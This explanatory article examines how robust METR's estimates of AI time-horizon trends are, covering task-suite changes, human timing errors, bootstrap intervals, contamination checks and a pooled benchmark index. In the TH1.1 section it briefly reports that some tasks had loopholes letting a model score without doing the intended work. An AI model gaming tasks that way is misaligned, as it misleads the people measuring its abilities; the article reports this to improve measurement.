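# How robust are estimates of AI capability trends? Sensitivity analyses for model time horizons

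## What is a time-horizon trend, and which parts of it can be fragile?

A time-horizon trend is an estimate of how fast AI models are improving, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months.

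In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart of this growth to Moore's law. They caution that Moore's law describes a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that can change with the estimator. Each point on the chart depends on choices about tasks, human timings, models and fits. A sensitivity analysis changes one of these choices, repeats the calculation and records how much the result changes. How much it can change depends on where the choice enters the calculation.

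### Tasks, human times and runs

METR's original task suite, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of one-step questions, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so METR could not estimate their horizons without tasks that take seconds. HCAST consists of agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, running commands and reading the output. These tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and the easiest amount to looking up a fact on Wikipedia. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research-engineering problems in machine learning.

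| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in TH1 | 66 | 97 | 7 |
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to about 30 hours | 8 hours each |
| Basis of human time | timed attempts | timed attempts for 76, estimates for 21 | fixed at 8 hours |
| Success of GPT-3 (stand-in model) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Success of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Success of o1 (December 2024) | 100% | 54% | 7% |

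Success rates from Kwa and colleagues show that the early end of the trend depends on SWAA, which separates GPT-3 from GPT-4 but hardly separates GPT-4 from o1. The recent end depends mostly on HCAST, which separates GPT-4 from o1 but provides almost no information about GPT-3.

METR measured human times on the HCAST tasks by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts in the same computer environment as the models. It averaged the successful times using the geometric mean, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. Its own staff did the same for SWAA. Where an HCAST task had no usable successful attempt, researchers estimated its human time. For RE-Bench, the human time is fixed at eight hours, and a model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

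Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR's web page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now gives the number as six. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at human performance.

Eight runs of a model on the same task provide much less evidence than eight independent observations would. Nguyen and Fithian found that in TH1.1, METR's later suite of 228 tasks, every run had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, with the success probabilities that a standard fit assigns, about 60% of pairs would have been unanimous. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, where the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The "50%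 chance" at the horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks the model can do, and only partly its luck on a given task. Adding more runs per task gives little new information compared with adding more tasks.

Tasks can overlap in what they test. The tasks in one HCAST family involve building crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can build one can often build the next. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Nine crossword tasks would together count as three, a compromise between counting every task fully and counting the whole family as one task.

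### A success curve for each model

The first step of the estimate takes one model at a time and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task and t is the task's human time. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit has two unknowns, h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope of the success curve, and a larger β means the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

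Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in the March 2025 version of the paper and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. These imply a β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), and for β = 1 the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The fitted chance of success is then about one in three for a two-hour task and about one in eleven for a ten-hour task. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a one-hour horizon fails at many half-hour tasks and completes some that take a person most of a day.

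On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count as equal progress, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian find this too simple. When they allow a nonlinear relation between the logarithm of human time and task difficulty, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 then takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even if a doubling time is well estimated, each doubling may not represent an equal gain in ability.

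METR borrowed the form of its curve from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. That theory usually uses the answers to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, so a model's horizon doesn't depend on other models' runs. This matters for every robustness check, because removing a model from the trend doesn't change the other horizons, but changing a task or its human time can change all of them.

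### A line through the horizons

The second step takes the frontier models, those with the longest measured horizon at their release, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log h = a + b · D

D is the date the developer announced the model, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope. The doubling time is ln 2 / b. A straight line in log horizon means that the horizon grows exponentially; METR also tried other curves. The first step does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so fitting the success curves does not force the horizons to line up by date. Their alignment is an empirical finding, and the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon.

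Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 212 days in March 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The current version of the paper, which includes results for the later models o3 and o4-mini, gives 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. This difference is small compared with the width of either interval. At the central estimates, horizons grow by a factor of about 3.3 or 3.4 a year. Across the March 2025 interval, the yearly factor ranges from 2.8 for a 249-day doubling time to 4.4 for a 171-day one.

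The intervals come from a three-level bootstrap. METR randomly draws task families from the suite with replacement, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and refits all the success curves and then the trend. It repeats this ten thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times. The three levels account for the correlations described above. Resampling single runs as if they were independent would make the interval far too narrow.

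This procedure measures how much the answer could vary if METR had drawn a different sample of similar tasks. It holds the list of models, the human times and the formula fixed. A mistake in any of these affects all ten thousand repetitions, so the interval can be narrow even when there is such a mistake.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

The effect of errors in human times depends on their pattern. Suppose every human time in the suite is off by the same factor k. Replacing t with k·t adds log k to every log t, and the success curve gives the same probabilities as before if log h also rises by log k. Every horizon is then k times as long and β is unchanged, so the whole trend line shifts up or down without changing the doubling time.

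Some of the best-known doubts about human times are roughly of this kind. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's main authors estimates that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of people's times would lengthen them by about 25%. When METR timed outside contractors on issues from one of its own software repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. If METR divided all its human times by such a factor, the horizons would shrink by the same factor. With a doubling time of 212 days, the trend would shift 1.3 to 2.4 years later but keep the same pace.

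That holds only if the factor is the same for short tasks and long ones. Suppose instead that the error grows with length, so that t becomes t^γ. Every log t is now γ times as large. The success curve gives the same probabilities as before if log h also becomes γ · log h and β becomes β/γ. The slope b of the trend is then γ times as steep, and the doubling time T becomes T/γ. With γ above 1, the recorded times exaggerate how much longer the long tasks are than the short ones, and progress looks faster than it was. With γ below 1 it looks slower. (METR's fits include a mild penalty on large coefficients, so for them these relations hold approximately.)

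The human times for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects, come from annotators who only sorted the tasks into broad bands. For the band "under 15 minutes", Kwa and colleagues used a midpoint of 3.9 minutes. When METR had people do four of those tasks, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. In the band from one to four hours, two timed tasks averaged 132 minutes, close to the assigned 120. The assigned times were therefore about eight times too low for the short tasks and about right for the long ones.

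The horizons change in the direction the algebra predicts. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rises sixfold on METR's tasks, from 6.4 to 39 minutes, and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.8 to 51 minutes. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' time estimates. Six timed tasks are thin evidence for that explanation, but the error is large and occurs where the explanation requires it.

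The METR note argues that such an error would not change the doubling time of the six-year trend much, because the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length. If the recorded times exaggerate the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest, with the error growing smoothly in between, then γ is 1 + log 2 / log 10,000, or about 1.08, and the true doubling time is 228 days instead of 212. A tenfold exaggeration gives a γ of 1.25 and a doubling time of 265 days, which does fall outside METR's interval.

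Recent, shorter trends are much more sensitive to errors in task length. The same note reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so systematically misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Such an error would affect only the newest models. Suppose long tasks are half as long as recorded, so that one doubling at the top of the chart is spurious. Between GPT-2 and o1 there were ten or more doublings, and removing one lengthens the doubling time by about a tenth. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both from 2024, there were only 2.6, and removing one lengthens the doubling time, calculated from the two end points, by about 60%.

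### What each kind of error does to a forecast

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why the slope deserves most of the scrutiny. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which differs slightly from both headline figures. One month of work is about 167 hours, or 257 times o1's horizon. Reaching it takes eight doublings, which at 218 days each puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release.

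If o1's horizon was really about 20 minutes, half the estimate, the trend needs one more doubling and the forecast date moves back by 218 days, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time is really twice the estimate, all eight doublings take twice as long and the date moves back by 4.8 years. A constant error in the horizons would have to reach a factor of about 256 to cause the same delay. Whether a given model's horizon is two hours or four therefore matters less for long-range forecasts than it may seem to, while a modest bias that varies with task length matters more because it can change the doubling time.

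### Why the slope is better known than any single horizon

Time-horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the METR note, there is no telling whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Intervals for earlier models extended about a factor of two in each direction. A trend line fitted through such estimates need not be equally uncertain.

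Much of the imprecision, however, is shared by many models. Tasks with the same human time differ widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite happens to contain the easier ones, the estimated horizons will be too long for all the models that those tasks help to measure. Models do tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues find that the success rates of two models across tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7, or about 0.4 after removing what task length predicts.

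An error shared by every model drops out of the slope. Least squares computes b as

b = Σ (D − D̄) · log h / Σ (D − D̄)²

where D̄ is the average release date and the sums run over the models. Add the same amount c to every log h, and the numerator changes by c · Σ (D − D̄). Deviations from an average sum to zero, so b stays where it was. Comparisons between two models benefit in the same way, since most of c cancels there too.

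The errors cancel only partly, because none affects GPT-2 and o3 equally. If the sampled eight-hour tasks happen to be easy, o3's estimated horizon rises but GPT-3's does not, since GPT-3 fails them all anyway. Easy SWAA questions raise GPT-3's estimate without helping o1, which already answers them all correctly. Either kind of sampling error changes the slope of the trend line, which is part of why the 2025 doubling time is still uncertain by about a fifth in each direction. The recent end of the trend has also become harder to estimate. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

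### The choices that can be varied

An analyst can change any of these while holding the rest of the calculation fixed:

- which tasks and benchmarks make up the suite, and how many lie at each length;
- whether one-step questions and agentic tasks belong on the same line;
- whether software, mathematics, cybersecurity and other domains get one trend or several;
- whose working time counts as human time, and whether someone measured it or estimated it;
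- how several people's times on one task become a single figure: the mean, the best or the worst;
- how much a large task family counts, with a weight of 1, 1/√n or 1/n per task;
- which models enter the regression, and from which year;
- whether D is the release date or an estimated date of training;
- the shape of the success curve, and the success rate at which one reads off the horizon;
- the tools a model gets, the number of runs, and the rule that turns a score into a success;
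- the curve through the log horizons: a straight line or something that bends.

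## What happens when tasks or benchmarks are added, removed or replaced?

In March 2026 METR reviewed the choices behind its time horizons and named task selection as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any statistical choice. Its roughly 230 tasks range from one-second questions to projects of up to 30 hours, so the kind of task that is common at a given length strongly affects the horizons there. METR had changed its tasks in January 2026, and such a change is a more demanding test of this effect than the bootstrap.

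### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to TH1, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. The tasks it removed or updated mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a loophole that let a model score without doing the intended work. Of the 53 updated tasks, 26 got a new human completion time. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new test software, which had a relatively small effect in its side-by-side comparison.

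METR tested 14 of its 33 models again. Its release lists both horizons for seven of them, here in minutes with 95% intervals:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
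| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Only the November 2023 GPT-4 has a new horizon outside its old interval. But the horizon estimates fell for both 2023 models and rose for all five 2025 models, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), raising the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

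Using the same models for both sets of horizons gives nearly the same result, so little of this change seems to come from METR having fitted the two trends to overlapping but different sets of models. A straight line through the six frontier models in the table (all but Claude Opus 4) has a doubling time of about 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons. Switching only the two GPT-4 models to their TH1.1 horizons gives 145 days, and switching only the four newer models gives 161. Most of the faster trend therefore comes from lower estimates for GPT-4, and the rest from higher estimates for recent models. The added long tasks probably contributed little to GPT-4's drop, since a model with a horizon of a few minutes has almost no chance at an eight-hour task in either suite.

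The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside TH1's interval. METR cautions that this offers little reassurance, because the interval describes what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 keeps 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, 102 of them unchanged. Replacing part of the suite moved the doubling time about as far in that direction as the interval allows for replacing all of it. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that the quantity it measures has changed slightly.

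### Why the six-year figure did not move

Over the whole period since 2019, METR reports a doubling time of 196 days with either suite. This agreement is only weak evidence that the long-run trend doesn't depend on the tasks, because both trend lines use the same horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR carried these over from TH1 because testing the three models again would have required significant changes to the software through which models use tools.

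Those three points strongly affect the slope because they lie far from the average release date. The two GPT-4 versions, whose horizons fell so much, lie close to that date, so lowering them bends the series without changing the slope much. METR does find that the combined series is slightly less straight than the old one.

Retesting the early models with the added tasks would not have shown whether the early part of the trend depends on the choice of tasks, because those models' horizons are based on the SWAA questions and all 73 added tasks are HCAST tasks. Testing this would require writing new one-step questions and running the early models on them.

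### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a horizon well requires many tasks of about that length, which the model completes about half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, argues that TH1 had too few such tasks. For most of 2025, frontier models had horizons of one to four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range.

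The post gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of the problem. The model succeeded in roughly 60% of its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all the two- to four-hour tasks, which lowered its success curve. There were only six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects, without direct evidence, that Anthropic had limited its models' cybersecurity training because cybersecurity counts as a dangerous capability.

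The post also notes that METR has published a description of every HCAST task. A developer could raise its models' time horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and may do so unintentionally, since developers want models to have those skills anyway. With so few tasks in the relevant range, one or two more successes would raise a horizon significantly, according to the post.

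METR staff replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One of the paper's authors disagreed with some of the claims but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. Another employee explained that horizons grow exponentially on this suite because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take, models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and longer tasks are consistently harder for models. Each additional point of score therefore raises the horizon by about the same percentage.

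That explanation lets us estimate how much one or two tasks matter. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models' TH1 horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so the horizon doubled with every five to six points on average. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that would be nine or ten tasks per doubling, so solving one more task would raise the horizon by about 8%, and solving two more would raise it by about 16%. This estimate is rough, and METR's weighting makes a task from a small family count for more. Still, it suggests that a single lucky success rarely changes the horizon much, while a cluster of related tasks can.

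The move to TH1.1 gives a better idea of the size of the error. Estimates rose for every model in the table with a TH1 horizon between one and four hours: by 18% for Claude Opus 4, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. At a doubling time of 131 days, GPT-5's correction equals nearly three months of progress. The critics were therefore right to distrust small differences between individual models in 2025. Their stronger suggestion, that the method produces an exponential trend almost automatically, is less well supported. As another commenter noted, the trend also depends on when each model solves additional tasks, and a long period without higher scores would have appeared as a flat stretch.

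### Private tasks only

Models may have seen some of the tasks during training. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public: 1 of the 66 SWAA questions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. They were published with a request not to train on them, which a developer could ignore or overlook. If training on them has inflated the results, horizons should fall when the public tasks are left out.

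In March 2026, METR re-estimated time horizons without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, which fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse.

The drop for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on four of the five tasks. Opus 4.6 reached 100% on three of these and 86% on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems outside RE-Bench. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

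The check can't fully separate these explanations. Leaving out the public tasks also leaves out every RE-Bench task, so it changes the kind of work in the suite as well as the risk of leaked solutions. The public HCAST tasks offer little help, because Opus 4.5 already had a perfect score on 26 of the 28, so a newer model that had memorised them would gain almost nothing. The check also doesn't address the worry in *How to game the METR plot*, because training on cybersecurity contests in general would improve results on private contests too.

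Removing RE-Bench mattered much less a year earlier. Kwa and colleagues list it among the changes to which their 2025 results were largely robust, and at that time even o1 succeeded on only 7% of RE-Bench runs. Tasks that every model fails contribute little to the differences between models, but once the newest model solves them and its predecessors don't, they can account for hours of its horizon. A removal check therefore has to be repeated with each generation of models.

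### The end of the suite

Opus 4.6 was so sensitive partly because it was near the upper limit of what the suite can measure. Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. On the success curve, a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has about a 3% chance of completing a 30-hour task, so the suite contains plenty of tasks that are too hard for it. With a 16-hour horizon and the same slope, the chance is 35%. Even the longest tasks then provide only weak evidence of where the curve falls, and a few successes or failures among them can shift the estimated horizon by hours.

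Adding long tasks helps narrow the intervals around the estimates. In TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. In TH1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, it is 2.3 times the estimate, though METR still calls the interval very wide. The improvement didn't last long. The warning about values above 16 hours came on 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

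The suite can therefore show that a new model's time horizon is beyond 16 hours, but not how far beyond. The last few tasks could bend a line fitted through such points up or down. Reanalysing existing runs cannot fix this, because the missing information has to come from longer tasks. These take a lot of work to build, because people need days to attempt them and judging success on realistic ones often requires a human.

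### Tidy and messy tasks

METR's tasks are neater than most work because they all have clear instructions and almost all are scored automatically. If models were improving quickly only on neat tasks, we could learn little about real jobs from the trend. To check this, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors. These include whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes by itself, whether the model has no ready way to check its answer, and whether the task requires coordinating several things in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

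Models do worse on messier tasks than task length predicts. Each additional messiness factor is associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate. However, improvement over time was similar on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

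This is encouraging for the trend but covers a narrow range of messiness. The average score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8, whereas the paper puts "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. The paper compares success rates on tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones, but gives no separate doubling times for the two halves. The researchers also picked factors that they expected to trouble current models, so the penalty for messiness may look larger than it is and may not carry over to much older or newer models.

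A small experiment in the same paper shows that it is difficult to predict what makes a task harder for a model. In a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more broadly. Replacing the original task with the scrambled one would make the suite messier and increase the time people need to complete it, but would also increase o1's measured horizon.

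### An index built from many benchmarks

Another way to test whether progress depends on the choice of tasks is to pool dozens of existing benchmarks and then take some away. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, publishes the index. The paper draws on 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models have taken only a small part of the benchmarks. It fits one equation to all the scores:

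score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. If a model has been tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark, its capability C is the same in both equations, so the difference between its scores indicates how much harder the second benchmark is. A newer model tested only on the hard benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as an older model tested only on the easy one. To have enough overlap between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer. They fixed the scale's arbitrary zero point and units by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a language test called WinoGrande,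 to 0 and its α to 1. Choosing a different benchmark changes the estimates only slightly.

The equation resembles METR's success curve, but difficulty is estimated from the models' scores instead of human time, so errors in human timings can't distort the index. However, all the values in the index are estimated together, so adding or removing a benchmark can change the estimated capability of every model, including models that were never tested on it.

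Ho and colleagues found that the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizons, which translates this pace into a doubling time of about four months. That is similar to METR's recent trend, but it is only partly independent evidence because the conversion comes from METR's horizons. The conversion does show the advantage of pooling benchmarks, since the pooled index accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough models in common. SWE-bench Verified predicts horizons worse than using their average would.

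### Dropping benchmarks from the index

Ho and colleagues tested how much the pace depends on the benchmark mix by removing a random part of the benchmarks and repeating the fit, for 100 random selections. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the selections gave between 0.43 and 0.64. With the paper's conversion held fixed, these limits correspond to doubling times of about 160 and 107 days. The benchmark mix can therefore change the estimated pace by around a fifth, close to the size of the change from TH1 to TH1.1, but growth is still rapid throughout that range.

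Removing benchmarks at random is unlikely to reveal the effect of a bias in the whole collection. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random selection from them will usually lean the same way. A more targeted test is to separate benchmarks by whether developers have a reason to train for them. Ho and colleagues call a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one large developer has publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

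Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report, equivalent to between two and three months of average progress. The difference isn't statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The test also measures a difference in level, which wouldn't change the trend's slope if all models gained the same 0.12 units from such training. The slope would be too steep only if newer models gained more than older ones, and the paper doesn't report separate growth rates for the two groups of benchmarks.

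Removing benchmarks of one type would change the ranking of models in predictable ways. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. With fewer coding benchmarks in the index, Gemini models would therefore score higher relative to Claude models, even if the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

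Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to benchmarks they trust, but they test the benchmark mix only through the random removal and the comparison by developer reporting. They publish no trend for a reweighted index and no fits that leave out one named benchmark at a time. The current weights are partly accidental because the equation uses one average score per benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence without adding any information. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 41 benchmarks. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks and recalculate the scores.

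## Can one-step questions and long agentic tasks share one trend?

In METR's task suite, the tasks that take humans less than about a minute are all one-step questions from SWAA, and the longer tasks are all agentic. A five-second horizon and a five-hour horizon therefore describe success at different kinds of work. Fitting a single trend line to both assumes that human time measures difficulty in the same way for each kind.

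### Why METR mixed them

METR first used only agentic tasks. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench and found a doubling time of about six months. The estimate was uncertain because only two of the models dated from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. Models from a wider range of dates would give a more precise slope, but older models fail nearly every agentic task. Any horizon well below the shortest task fits such results equally well, so METR added the shorter SWAA tasks.

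The 66 SWAA questions lowered the shortest human time in the suite from one minute to under two seconds. In three of the five SWAA families, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which file is the right one, which team should investigate an alert, or which action a request needs. In the other two, it fills in a single missing word of code or does simple arithmetic. The model gets no tools in any of the families. METR's writers drafted 71 questions without running any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person had failed.

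METR also had to time people differently on SWAA questions, because its usual test environment adds seconds to tens of seconds to every attempt, and many of the questions take less time than that. Staff instead used a web app that started timing after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered. The usual environment's overhead would make it hard to time an agentic task that lasts only a few seconds.

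GPT-2 never attempted the agentic tasks because it can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's agent software. Kwa and colleagues recorded each one as a failure, reasoning that even GPT-3, which is far more capable, fails them all. Deleting these entries has a negligible effect, as the formula for the success curve suggests. With a horizon of three seconds and a slope of 1, a model's fitted chance of success on a four-minute task is about 1%, so recording a failure adds almost no information.

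Guessing is a bigger concern for the early models. GPT-2 got 40% of the SWAA questions right, but random guessing already yields 25% on the multiple-choice ones, and the success curve doesn't account for this. If all 66 questions were multiple-choice, GPT-2 would have answered only 20% correctly without guessing. With a slope of 1, its horizon would then be about 2.7 times shorter. The same correction would make GPT-3's horizon about 1.6 times shorter. These are upper limits, because some questions ask for a missing word of code, which is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing doesn't meaningfully affect their results. This is plausible because even a factor of 2.7 is less than one and a half doublings, and the horizon doubled ten or more times between GPT-2 and o1.

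### The break at one minute

The success curves fit fairly well overall, but Kwa and colleagues point out that success rates change abruptly between SWAA and HCAST. The change is clearest for GPT-3.5, which answered 95% of the SWAA questions correctly but scored about 1% across HCAST. A curve with a slope of 1 that passes through 95% at ten seconds gives a 24% chance of success on a ten-minute task and 5% on a one-hour task, and HCAST includes many tasks shorter than an hour. METR's fit can accommodate the drop by giving GPT-3.5 a steeper slope, but that doesn't explain why the drop occurs.

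Length may not be the only cause. A model that crosses the boundary must also start using tools, and the two changes can't be separated using this suite because it contains no one-step questions that take people ten minutes or agentic tasks that take them ten seconds. The transcripts suggest that tool use matters. In one run, GPT-3 wrote commands without the required tags even after a reminder of the format, an error that would make a model fail even a very short Wikipedia search.

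Later progress also involved noticing and recovering from mistakes, an ability that one-step questions can't measure. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs of the November 2023 GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of o1 by cause. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 of the o1 failures. The same GPT-4 model had already scored 97% on SWAA, whose one-step questions give a model no chance to correct a mistake.

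There is also a gap in task lengths between the two datasets. Most SWAA questions take people between 2 and 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well they can measure horizons in between. The gap spans a factor of 16, or four doublings, which is more than two years of progress at 212 days per doubling. GPT-3.5 passes nearly all the tasks below the gap and fails nearly all those above it, so its 50% point lies somewhere in between, and the exact estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

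### Agentic tasks on their own

METR checked whether the agentic tasks alone would have predicted its six-year trend. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, then extended it back to 2019. In March 2025, they reported a doubling time of 191 days for this trend and 212 days for all tasks over the whole period, and judged that the two trends matched well. In the current version of the paper, the figures are 172 and 207 days, and they write that the recent trend may be faster, although the difference is within the margin of error.

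Small differences in doubling time compound over the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Extrapolated back from GPT-4, the 191-day trend gives GPT-2 a horizon about 1.7 times shorter than the 212-day trend does. Between the 172-day and 207-day trends, the factor is 2.7. Even that is modest compared with the total rise over those four years, which was more than a hundredfold.

In this check, the agentic tasks show rapid growth by themselves, so the exponential growth does not appear only because METR joined easy questions to hard tasks. SWAA should also have little influence on the horizons of models from GPT-4 onwards. A model with a five-minute horizon and a slope of 1 has a fitted success rate of 97% on ten-second questions, close to GPT-4's actual SWAA score of 98%.

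The check is much weaker for the years before 2023. It changes both the tasks and the period, and the only agentic results from those years show models failing almost completely. The two doubling times could still have agreed if models had improved more slowly at agentic work before 2023 and SWAA had made that progress look faster.

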